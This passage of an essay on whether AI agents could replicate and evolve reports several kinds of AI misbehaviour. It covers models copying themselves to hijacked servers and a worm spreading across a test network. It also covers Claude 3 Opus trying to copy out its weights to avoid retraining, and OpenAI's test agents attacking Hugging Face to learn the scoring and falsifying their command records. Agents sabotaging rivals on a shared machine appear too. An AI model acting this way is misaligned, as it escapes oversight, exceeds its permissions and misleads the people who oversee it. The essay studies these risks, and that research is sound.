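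The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so its success rate falls from 19% to 7% if refusals count as failures. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs and produced a working copy in 12 of the other 36.

### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves again. They saved the state of a machine after a successful copy, then started the copied Qwen3.5-122B against a new target with a different weakness. The model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The copies had the same weights as the original, so the decline probably came from differences in the targets or in how the previous agent had set up the machine.

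These rates are low but don't rule out growth, because a copy can try more than once. At 6% per attempt, a copy needs about 17 attempts for R to reach 1. The model refused in 327 of 421 runs at the third step, and counting those refusals as failed attempts raises the number needed to about 70.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a computer in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and then the researchers stopped it. Each machine already had the address of the next target. The demonstration is clear evidence that a copy can make another copy, but one successful chain isn't enough to estimate how often that would happen.

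Palisade also built a public simulator, in which Claude Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours. Starting from one copy, the population doubled about every 53 minutes. According to The Decoder, the simulator uses the measured success rates and copying times and assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so in ecological terms it has no carrying capacity. At the same pace, another twelve hours would bring the total to 169 million.

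The researchers call the 13,000 an upper limit because their targets were weakly defended and the agents knew which machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, each copy would have to find a vulnerable server with enough graphics processors and disk space for a large model. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable processors, and finding exploitable servers among them is probably the main obstacle.

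The simulated Opus copies are also hypothetical because, in the actual tests, Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B rather than a copy of itself. Qwen would have had to make the next copy, and it succeeded in 19% of runs against the same first target, compared with 81% for Opus.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

A single copy of a worm can infect several machines, unlike in a chain, where each copy makes one more. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an AI-driven worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. The team, led from the University of Toronto, gave the machines weaknesses that are common in the real world. The worm used a language model to work out an approach to each machine, whereas earlier worms carried a fixed set of attacks. Scientific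 American reports that the researchers didn't identify the model but said that anyone could download it.

Over 15 runs of seven days each, the worm gained elevated access to an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The longest line of descent in a run averaged 5.1 generations, and the longest in any run was seven. The paper states that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by 31.3, the average number of vulnerabilities the worm correctly identified.

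Of the 20.4 machines infected on average, those with a suitable graphics processor received their own copy of the language model. Small devices received only the agent software and sent their requests to an infected machine that was running the model. These devices extended the worm's reach but depended on the more powerful machines to keep working. Guan and colleagues point out that no single machine controlled the worm, since any infected machine with a suitable processor could host the model.

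The worm was slow by the standards of its predecessors. It reached a new machine about once every eight hours on average, while Slammer infected over 90% of its potential targets worldwide within ten minutes. But it was more flexible, using published security advisories to exploit three weaknesses that had become public only after the model's training data ended. Slammer could not have done this because it had only the one method of attack written into its code.

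The experiment shows that an AI-driven worm can sustain itself for several generations on a vulnerable, undefended network, but not how far it would get against active defenders. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, so a criminal version might be stealthier.

### Models too large for cheap devices

Homes contain much more poorly protected hardware than data centres do, but most household devices have little memory and slow processors. On 12 October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments on whether AI models could spread across such devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes a test on eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, with an access route deliberately left open. GLM-5.2, a downloadable model with 744 billion weights, completed the sequence of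 steps on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other.

GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about one-ninetieth its size, on each imitated device, rather than copying itself. The test therefore showed that a large model could organise the spread of a small one, but not that the small one could continue the process. No other downloadable model in the test completed the sequence without GLM-5.2 directing it. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" succeeded, so the stronger ones were presumably not available to download.

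Smaller models could do parts of the job. Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion weights, got a model running on eight of nine kinds of hardware. These weren't all cheap gadgets, as they included powerful machines such as a PC with a high-end graphics card.

GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte. The Android TV boxes that Anthropic used in another experiment had 4 GB of memory each, so it would take at least 250 of them to hold the model. Anthropic instead split Gemma4-26B, a model with about 25 billion weights, across 15 of the boxes, which cost about $55 each. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 500-token answer, roughly a page of text, takes about 21 minutes.

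Installing a model takes far more text than that, because the agent has to write commands, read the results and correct its mistakes. Anthropic estimated from the measured speeds that Gemma4-26B would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a model on a new host, or roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens at 0.39 tokens a second. Qwen3.5-9B would need 28 to 51 hours.

A group of 15 boxes would have to keep working throughout the set-up. If each box had a 5% chance of being switched off in that time, the chance of all 15 staying on would be only 46%. A better design might replace missing boxes automatically, but that would require spare devices and more network traffic.

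Slow copying can still produce a large outbreak if the copies survive long enough. Anthropic considered a fleet the size of Kimwolf, a network of more than two million hijacked devices, which could hold about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years even at 28 hours each, but a growing population of agents would share that work. If every group of 15 devices, enough for one copy, added one new group every 71 hours and none ever failed, the fleet would reach that size in 17 doublings, or about 50 days. At 150 hours per doubling, it would take 106 days.

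That calculation is as unrealistic as Palisade's simulator, since it assumes perfect success and unlimited vulnerable devices. Even under those assumptions, Anthropic estimated that the whole fleet would have only as much computing capacity for running models as about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre processors. Sending files of several gigabytes to each new group would also make the spread easy to notice. Hintze likewise expects attempts to copy a current large model secretly to be easy to detect, though better hardware and algorithms could change that.

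Smaller models have already come closer on more powerful machines. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in a third of Palisade's runs, and the Toronto worm's model fitted on a single graphics processor. Both had help from the software around them. Palisade split the work between two agents so that neither filled its context window, and the Toronto team's software supplied technical information the model lacked. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier tests underestimated small models by giving them too little of this help.

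Anthropic projected from past gains on a general index of AI ability that a model with about 30 billion weights could become capable of replication by the end of 2026. The projection is uncertain because a model may improve on general tests without becoming equally reliable at the sequence of steps replication requires. Even if it is right, a model of that size would still run slowly on a cheap TV box. *Personality self replicators* describes an agent defined by about 50 KB of text files, which doesn't need to move weights if it can use a model running elsewhere.

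### Copying without being told

The evidence for unprompted copying is much weaker. Pan and colleagues staged one trial in which an agent read that a system upgrade would permanently shut down its old version. They had told it to analyse the upgrade file and to "maintain the system's persistent operation", but had not mentioned copying. The agent chose to copy itself to another machine, but the instruction had given it a reason to keep the old system running, so the trial is weak evidence that an agent would copy itself without such a goal.

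Air and colleagues cite two other experiments that used similar pressures. In one, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, depending on the set-up, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models it tested tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a group of connected machines. These experiments show that particular situations can lead models to try to copy themselves without a direct order, but they don't measure how often such situations would arise in ordinary use.

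AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its own evaluations, even though success on its replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. This doesn't rule out attempts under conditions that AISI didn't create. People could also release a self-copying agent on purpose, even if the model had no tendency to copy itself unprompted. Outside experts told Live Science, in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, that they worried more about criminals automating known attacks than about AI acting on its own.

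None of these experiments shows that an AI system has sustained itself by copying outside a laboratory. Anthropic said in October 2026 that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company's own tests had not shown a model spreading across real household devices.

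## Agents, personas and behaviours that spread through use

Like Spiegelman's RNA, parts of an AI system can multiply without copying themselves, because people or other agents pass them on. Such a part may be a folder of text files, a prompt that brings out a particular character, or a trick for passing a test, all far smaller than a model's weights.

### Agents made of text files

OpenClaw, a free program that became popular in early 2026, turns a language model of the user's choice into an agent with a memory, tools and messaging accounts. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes the text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. These hold the agent's persona, operating instructions, notes on its tools and a profile of its user, and the program shows them to the model at every turn. Other files hold its long-term memory and daily logs. The agent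 can edit all of these files, including its own instructions.

*Personality self replicators*, which eggsyntax posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, argues that such agents could start spreading before models can reliably copy their own weights. Only the files that define the agent, about 50 KB, have to move, because anyone can download the rest of the software. An agent with access to its owner's hosting account could rent a server, install OpenClaw, upload its files and start the copy. Over a slow home connection, uploading the files would take about a second even if they had grown to 1 MB, while uploading a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days.

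The copy is so small because it uses a model that somebody else runs instead of containing its own. Like Tierra's parasites, it depends on a host, in this case model time, which usually costs money. eggsyntax suggests it might use free hosting or its owner's credit card at first, and later earn money from odd jobs, cryptocurrency schemes or scams.

This dependence also gives people several ways to shut such agents down. Hosting companies can close the servers, model providers can refuse the requests, and payment services can cut off the money. Somebody could also exploit a security flaw in the agents' software. But an agent might move to a host that no single company controls, or switch to a downloadable model. In the comments, eggsyntax expected the first wave to do little harm because downloadable models were still poor at long tasks, so a few companies could block it. That protection has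 probably weakened since, judging by the results of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, in Anthropic's October tests.

Other commenters doubted that the agents could get that far.

- One argued that a capable agent needs an expensive model, and that petty cryptocurrency fraud would not pay for many of them. The same commenter ran an OpenClaw agent and found that it hardly did anything without asking permission. He expected both obstacles to shrink within six to nine months, as downloadable models improved.
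- Another pointed out that websites are good at detecting bots, so an agent may fail when it tries to open the accounts it needs.

A third commenter expected the agents to spread by having many offspring, each given few resources. A parent with 500 million tokens to pass on could give them all to one copy, or 5 million each to a hundred copies. If each of the hundred had an independent 5% chance of becoming self-supporting, the chance that at least one would succeed is over 99%. Repeated releases help an invasive species establish itself in the same way. But copies of one agent share its weaknesses, so their outcomes would not be fully independent.

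Variation and inheritance follow from the design, because an agent can change its files and a copy made afterwards starts with the changed version. It is only an inference that some variants would leave more copies than others, since the post describes a threat and not an outbreak. eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from this threat in 2026 at below 20%.

### How much the agents did by themselves

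Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues. That number is little evidence of whether agents can spread without help, because people set up agents and can register many accounts. eggsyntax found it hard to tell whether posts were faked by humans, prompted by them or more or less spontaneous, and noted in March that the site had already lost nearly all its momentum.

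*Agents of Chaos* gives clearer evidence because the researchers could see whether a human or an agent started each action. In February 2026 they ran six OpenClaw agents, four on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them over two weeks. OpenClaw prompts each agent every 30 minutes to check for tasks, and agents can also schedule their own. The agents rarely used either feature to pursue a goal. Humans started most of their actions, and the agents kept asking for detailed instructions even when told to act on their own.

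Those results support the commenters who doubted that such agents would soon spread. The agents needed a lot of human help just to set up email accounts. One agent, told to check its email and respond when appropriate, answered the same messages repeatedly. Another agreed to keep a stranger's secret, reset its email setup to protect the secret, and lost access to its mail. An agent that loses its own accounts this easily would have trouble keeping a copy of itself running.

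Shapira and colleagues did, however, see unsafe practices pass from one agent to another. They wanted to find out which failures were possible, not how often they occurred, and they gave the agents more freedom than OpenClaw's makers recommend. They did not measure whether some practices spread better than others.

### Personas that users pass on

People can also spread a persona by copying text between conversations. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez describes chatbot personas that shared an odd set of interests, especially spirals, and encouraged users to bring out more personas like them. She traced almost all of these "Spiral Personas" to ChatGPT, probably to GPT-4o. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also carried personas over to other companies' models, often at the chatbot's suggestion.

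Some users pasted their chatbot's text into replies to other accounts, so two chatbots were in effect talking through their users. CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a summary of Lopez's findings, quotes a Reddit user who joked that people had become "copy and paste bots". It also reports that in about 30% of cases the personas began projects, such as spreading seeds.

According to *On Lopez's "The Rise of Parasitic AI"* (2026), a pseudonymous essay, Lopez worked through a year of public posts by people with strong attachments to chatbot personas, so the 30% is not a share of all chatbot users. The sample leaves out anyone who had such a conversation and never posted about it, so it favours the personas that made people post. It can't show how common the pattern is, or how many new conversations each seed started, which is what R would measure here. Public posts also can't reliably show whether an idea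 first came from the user or the chatbot.

Lopez's cases also don't show how much the personas inherited from one another, because the same model can produce the same themes in unconnected conversations. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a writing workshop for AI agents in which several agents, in separate runs and with no guidance on subject matter, called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Spirals could recur for the same reason. A persona that appears in a different company's model after somebody pastes in a seed is better evidence of inheritance. Researchers could test for inheritance by giving seeds and ordinary prompts of the same length to fresh copies of several models and comparing the results.

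The word "parasitic" is disputed too. Lopez considered many cases benign and psychosis the exception. A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggested that users who believe the personas are sentient may think they are giving humanitarian aid, which would make their behaviour misguided altruism. But a user's motives for posting a seed don't affect how well it spreads.

Raymond Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, argues that the replicator is the underlying idea or pattern of text, and that the persona is more like a symptom. He proposes that if the personas are still much alike in late 2026, strong selection is unlikely. Diversity would be harder to interpret, because a chatbot can rewrite a seed to suit its next reader, so seeds could change and improve without selection. Lopez's examples show variation and make inheritance plausible, but differences in fitness remain a guess.

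### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

Users' attachment to a model can also keep it in use. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some under the slogan "Keep4o". Within days, OpenAI gave paying customers access again. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The protests kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six more months but did not create a new variant. They lengthened the infectious period, one of the three factors that make up R0, because the model had more time to start conversations that produce seeds. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written with AI assistance, claims that some users sent OpenAI's employees death threats in the model's own words. Even if that is true, most people who defend a product they like do so without being prompted by it.

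The essay also says that in April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that its safety team had called too flattering and that test users had come back to more often. If companies regularly kept the versions people grew attached to, they would be selecting for attachment as breeders select for a trait. But this example is mixed evidence, because OpenAI withdrew that version within days. Versions clearly vary, and later models may inherit traits through their training, but one model that stayed a little longer doesn't show that attachment decides which models have successors.

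### Behaviour that spread through a message board

The best evidence of one agent's behaviour spreading to others comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work alone, but some left notes in a service that all of them used to install software, and it became a message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

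OpenAI had started these agents, so the attack's growth did not come from agents copying themselves. Information spread from agent to agent and outlasted the agents that posted it. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board handed its accumulated work to a newer agent when its computing budget was running low. The newer agent then organised much of the work.

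Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in. Reading the board could have persuaded them, or they could have made the same choice independently because they were similar agents stuck on similar problems. There is good evidence that methods spread through the board. METR tracked a technique for falsifying the record of an agent's own commands from its first posting until about 7% of the agents in its sample had used it.

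Evidence that willingness to attack also spread is weaker. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated because it recognised that the attack was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". But Anderson (2026) points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI's figures fit this. 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group that none of its models had solved, which made up only 22% of the test. A few agents read the board and refused to take part.

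OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

Agents posted competing methods on the board, which provided variation, and later agents adopted them, which provided a kind of inheritance. Some methods attracted more users than others, but nobody has shown which features made them more popular. The closest thing to selection happened earlier, in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and complex forms of cheating had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced the cheating. OpenAI thinks the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work in teams. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose.

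Anderson warns that shutting down groups of agents could favour the most persistent and covert ones. He notes that OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board in early July, when it rebuilt the software service, and that agents had set up another by 8 July. This is a weak example of selection, because the messages on the first board were gone. The new board more likely came from a tendency of the agents' shared model than from a hardier group that survived.

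Activity on the board fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended at once for reasons METR could not establish. The next day Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access. Agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert led the company to begin shutting down the tests. Anderson also cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs through public code repositories, so the problem isn't confined to one company's models. But he also cites a 2026 study by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found that the spread of harmful ideas between agents is easy to prevent for now.

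### Agents competing for one machine

Agents that share a machine may also compete. In tests that Anthropic published in August 2026, three copies of the same model shared a machine, and each had to rewrite a program in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, and each run lasted four hours.

The agents soon treated one another as saboteurs. They locked rivals' accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' programs, and disguised their own programs as a rival's. Mirai's variants also fought over devices, but they used attacks that programmers had written in advance, whereas these agents devised their own during the test.

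The outcome depended on the model. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some an agent had won by force and then backed down. Some Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide which language ran fastest, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them.

This was competition without natural selection. The three agents started with the same weights and differed mainly in their instructions, and winning did not produce more agents like the winner. Anthropic describes some of the sabotage programs as self-replicating, but it doesn't report whether their copies varied or which left the most descendants. If people later ran more copies of whichever model won such contests, that would add the missing differences in fitness.

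Agents can also exhaust a shared resource without attacking each other. Anthropic had a group of them submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. They all ended up using programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

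## Whether natural selection would act on AI agents as it did in these cases

Whether natural selection would shape AI agents depends on how accurately they are copied, where their differences come from, and who or what selects among them. The table compares AI agents with the earlier cases on these points.

| Case | What is copied | How exactly | Source of variation | Who or what selects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
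| Tumour | A cell and its DNA | Closely, less so once repair fails | Mutations and broken chromosomes | Neighbouring cells, immune system, drugs |
| Dog tumour | Cells passed on in mating | Closely | Mutations, and mitochondria taken from hosts | Mostly chance |
| Cane toads | Half of each parent's genes | Genes closely, combinations not | New combinations of genes, and mutations | Survival and breeding; distance also sorts fast toads from slow ones |
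| Myxoma virus | The virus's DNA | Closely | Mutations | How long a sick rabbit can infect mosquitoes |
| Morris worm | A program | Exactly | None | Nothing, since all copies are alike |
| Mirai | A program | Exactly | Programmers' edits | Competition for devices, and programmers |
| Tierra | A program | 3 to 8% of new programs contain an error | Flipped bits | Competition for memory and processor time |
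| AI agents | Weights, agents' text files, training methods | Files exactly, new models only roughly | Developers' changes, agents' edits, borrowed code | Developers, customers and users, so far |

No one chooses which cells survive in a tumour. *Artificial Intelligence in Tumor Evolution* describes how areas short of oxygen, or out of reach of immune cells, favour different clones. With AI agents, people make most of the changes and choose most of the survivors. The main dispute is over how much this protects against runaway replication.

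### Hendrycks's argument

In his 2023 paper, Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. He first argues that AI meets Lewontin's three conditions. Agents will vary because a military, a company and a private user want different things from them. They will differ in fitness because people adopt some designs more than others.

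For Hendrycks, inheritance requires only that each version resemble the one before, so it can happen without reproduction. One of his examples is web browsers. Internet Explorer lost its users to rivals such as Google's Chrome, and Microsoft built Internet Explorer's replacement on the same technology as Chrome. Microsoft's browser now uses much of Chrome's design, without Chrome having reproduced in the ordinary sense.

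The premise is sound, but it makes the replicator the training data and methods rather than the model's weights. When a company uses an old model's data and methods to train a new model from scratch, a trait of the old model reappears only if the training produces it again.

Hendrycks then argues that competition leaves people little real choice. A company that checks every decision its AI makes will be slower than one that doesn't, so checks disappear. He compares an agent told never to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can and more, so on average it should do better at its task, and other companies will copy it. If people choose whatever keeps them competitive, he regards nearly all industrial AI development as natural rather than artificial selection.

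But competition can also reward safer products. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that airlines compete partly on safety. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 revealed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, although early critics expected competition to erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its makers understand it less well than engineers understand a reactor.

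A more important difference for Hendrycks's example is that an unsafe plane endangers the airline's own customers, whereas an agent that breaks the law for its owner usually harms other people. Customers have less reason to avoid such an agent, so its fitness depends heavily on how often courts or regulators catch its owner, and Hendrycks's argument is strongest where they rarely do.

Finally, Hendrycks argues that selection will favour selfish traits. He calls behaviour selfish if it helps an agent's information to spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. He then argues that none of the usual ways evolution produces cooperation would protect humans. Returning favours, for example, benefits an AI agent only while humans have something to offer it.

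Helping relatives can also evolve, because relatives often carry the same genes. The usual rule is that such help spreads if rb > c, where r is relatedness (not a growth rate), b is the relative's gain in reproduction and c is the helper's loss. Two copies of one model have an r of 1, so selection would favour any help between them for which b is greater than c. Between a model and a human r is roughly zero, so selection would not favour helping humans by this route.

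The rule describes what would evolve, not how agents behave before selection has acted on them. The three agents that Anthropic put on one machine had identical weights but still sabotaged one another, presumably because nobody had selected them for helping their copies.

### The domestication reply

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI meets a broad definition, which includes dog breeding, but then predicts the results of a narrower kind, in which nobody chooses which variants reproduce.

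People have bred many dogs for gentleness and obedience. The dogs vary, their puppies inherit the differences, and owners often kill an aggressive dog or prevent it from breeding. All three conditions hold, yet selection favours the opposite of selfishness. Even if the initial differences were random, breeders determined which ones lasted.

Boudry and Friederich count a species as domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by that test, since most choose their own mates. AI models have so far been fully domesticated, because people decide which ones to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly different copies of itself. Domesticated AI could still be dangerous, since people have bred some dogs to be vicious and an army could do the same with AI.

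A capable model might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide any trait they would reject. Boudry and Friederich reply that a model which hides its selfishness is already selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. For natural selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be a little more selfish than the last without its developers noticing and reacting.

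This answers Hendrycks, but training could still produce the trait for some other reason. If developers couldn't see the trait, they couldn't select against it and would go on copying it, even though selection had not created it.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In the abstract of a 2026 PNAS paper, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper divides this evolution into two scenarios. In breeder scenarios, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios, selection arises from an open environment. Tierra fits the ecosystem scenario, though it was confined to a simulated computer.

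The paper also argues, in passages quoted in Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, that AI could become dangerous before it matches human intelligence. A virus needs no intelligence to cause an epidemic, so the ability to evolve may matter sooner than the ability to reason.

According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry fears a "major transition" in evolution in which AI replaces or dominates humans. Biologists use the term for events such as the merger of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg consider a different outcome, in which humans and AI come to function as one evolutionary individual. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* calls this idea speculative. AI systems have so far appeared as subordinate products and tools, not as partners in such a union.

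The two sides disagree mostly about how close AI is to the ecosystem scenario. Müller and colleagues think some current methods are moving towards it, and their main example is the Darwin Gödel Machine. This program keeps an archive of coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result on programming tasks. The changes can also make the agents better at making further changes. Boudry argued in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) that the scenario is further away than they suggest. He points out that people chose the programming tests that largely determine which of these agents are used to make new versions.

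Boudry is right that this is breeding, but breeders who choose a test don't choose the changes that pass it, so the result can surprise them even when they control all the reproduction. The candidate repair in GenProg that deleted the correct answers also scored well on a test that people had written.

Müller and colleagues had already objected to the domestication argument in their original paper, saying that nobody centrally controls the copying of downloadable models and that users, hobbyists and competitors all select for different things. Boudry replies that dogs and medieval crops also had thousands of separate breeders, and that varied preferences make it less likely that one selfish type will win everywhere. The second point holds only where preferences differ. If nearly every user likes flattery, thousands of independent breeders will select for it.

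They also objected that farmers select for traits such as milk yield or the size of corn, which hardly affect how easy a species is to control, while AI developers select for cognitive ability, which narrows the gap that lets humans stay in charge. Dogs show that breeders cared more about tameness than this comparison suggests, but the worry about AI's cognitive ability doesn't depend on how animals were bred.

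Boudry's counterexample is chess programs, which now play far better than any human but have not become harder to control. They are a weak test because they can only choose moves on a board, while an agent with network access and passwords can use greater ability in many more ways. Neither example shows whether selection for ability would also make agents seek power.

### What breeders can see

Boudry published a shorter version of his argument as a letter to PNAS in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that developers can judge complex systems only by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. Suppose a model fails badly once in 100,000 tasks. A company that tests it on 3,000 tasks has about a 3% chance of seeing a failure. If customers then give it ten million tasks, they should expect about 100 failures.

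Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders never understood the genetics of their dogs either, and did well enough by keeping the animals they liked. That is true, but the history of breeding also supports the other side. His paper with Friederich mentions that breeding sometimes produced poisonous potatoes when a dormant gene became active again. Breeders could not see the danger in advance, and the harm depended on how many people ate the potatoes before somebody noticed.

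The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues say that deception, whether it evolved or resulted from training, gives AI systems leverage over people and might help them gain the ability to replicate. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate text written by people who deceive. He argues that deception in biology helps the deceiver have more offspring, whereas fooling people has no effect on a released model's future copies.

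The last claim is too strong. Companies watch how people respond to a model and can use those responses to choose or train the next one. If users prefer a confident false answer to "I don't know", a model that gives such answers may have more successors. Boudry can fairly say that nobody has shown this happening over many generations.

Müller and colleagues also appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for cost-effective measures against serious harm before the science is certain. The principle can be a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that AI has begun to evolve in the way they fear. Boudry objects that caution has drawbacks of its own, such as delays to vaccines and nuclear power.

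### Exact copies and slow generations

Copying a model's weights produces less variation than copying a cell's DNA. According to Boudry and Friederich, the machinery that copies DNA gets about one letter in 100,000 wrong, but proofreading and repair reduce this to at most about one in ten billion in cells with a nucleus. A human cell has roughly six billion pairs of letters, so each division would add at most about 0.6 mutations on average. A billion divisions would therefore produce up to about 600 million mutations, while a billion correct copies of a model's weights would produce none.

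Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses lack variation too. AI agents differ from these viruses because people and agents keep editing them. A company adjusts the weights, a customer writes new instructions, and an OpenClaw agent changes the files that define it. If the copies inherit these edits, all of Lewontin's conditions can hold even though the copying is perfect.

Hendrycks expects AI to evolve quickly because its generations can be short, and suggests that millions could pass in a human lifetime. Even one million generations in 80 years would require a new one every 42 minutes. An agent's text files could go through generations that quickly, but large models that developers have to train could not. In Hintze's work, even the child of a small language model took about two days to teach.

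A variant with a 5% advantage needs 283 generations to go from one in a million to half the population. That would take about six days if agents copied their files every half hour, a year and a half at one generation every two days, and 71 years if a generation were a new model every three months. Companies can spread a favoured model much faster than that by replacing all their old copies at once, but that would be selection by the companies rather than natural selection.

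### Changes guided by prediction or borrowed from others

Mutations arise in toads whether or not they help them, whereas programmers change AI agents to produce an intended effect. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that evolvable AI could inherit improvements acquired during use and improve itself by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

If one in 10,000 random changes helped, but one in 20 changes suggested by a language model did, finding an improvement would take 500 times as many attempts on average with random changes as with the model's suggestions. The gain would be smaller if the model were good only at the kinds of change it had seen before. A gain also isn't guaranteed, since in Hintze's block game the search went about as fast without a language model.

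AI systems can also take working parts from other systems. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares this to bacteria acquiring antibiotic resistance genes from quite different bacteria. An AI might predict which ability it needs and then find code that provides it. Something like this already happens between agents. OpenAI's agents, for example, copied a method for falsifying records from a message board. Tumour cells usually can't share useful mutations this way.

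Both sides accept that AI changes in these ways but draw opposite conclusions. Müller and colleagues expect evolution to be alarmingly fast. Boudry and Friederich think it becomes less Darwinian. Large planned changes replace the gradual accumulation of small ones, and borrowing mixes the lines of descent, so natural selection explains less. Boudry and Friederich treat this as a matter of degree, following Godfrey-Smith, who places populations in a "Darwinian space" according to features such as how accurately they reproduce and how smoothly small changes lead to improvements.

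Borrowing can also separate useful traits from harmful ones. In a tumour, a harmful mutation can spread because it sits in the same cell as a useful one. If an agent codes well but lies to its users, a company can copy its coding methods into a more honest agent. This works only if the company can tell which parts of the agent produce the good code and which produce the lying. A criminal could just as easily copy the parts that produce the lying.

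The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who warn about AI for a formal model instead of verbal arguments. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) offers one that separates three processes. Darwinian evolution selects among existing AI models or agents, Lamarckian evolution passes what one AI model has learned on to the next, and agent-directed evolution lets agents decide where to search for improvements. The formal model also allows for the target of these processes to be wrong, in which case better prediction would lead a system to an unwanted outcome sooner.

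### Flattery and other unwanted traits

People can select for a trait without wanting or noticing it. Hendrycks gives flattery as an example. The people who rate a model's answers reward what they believe is true, so an answer that agrees with a mistaken rater can score better than a correct one. A model that only appears useful may also win customers from one that is useful.

The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites, helps to show what would happen next. It divides the change in a trait's average over one generation into two parts:

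Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

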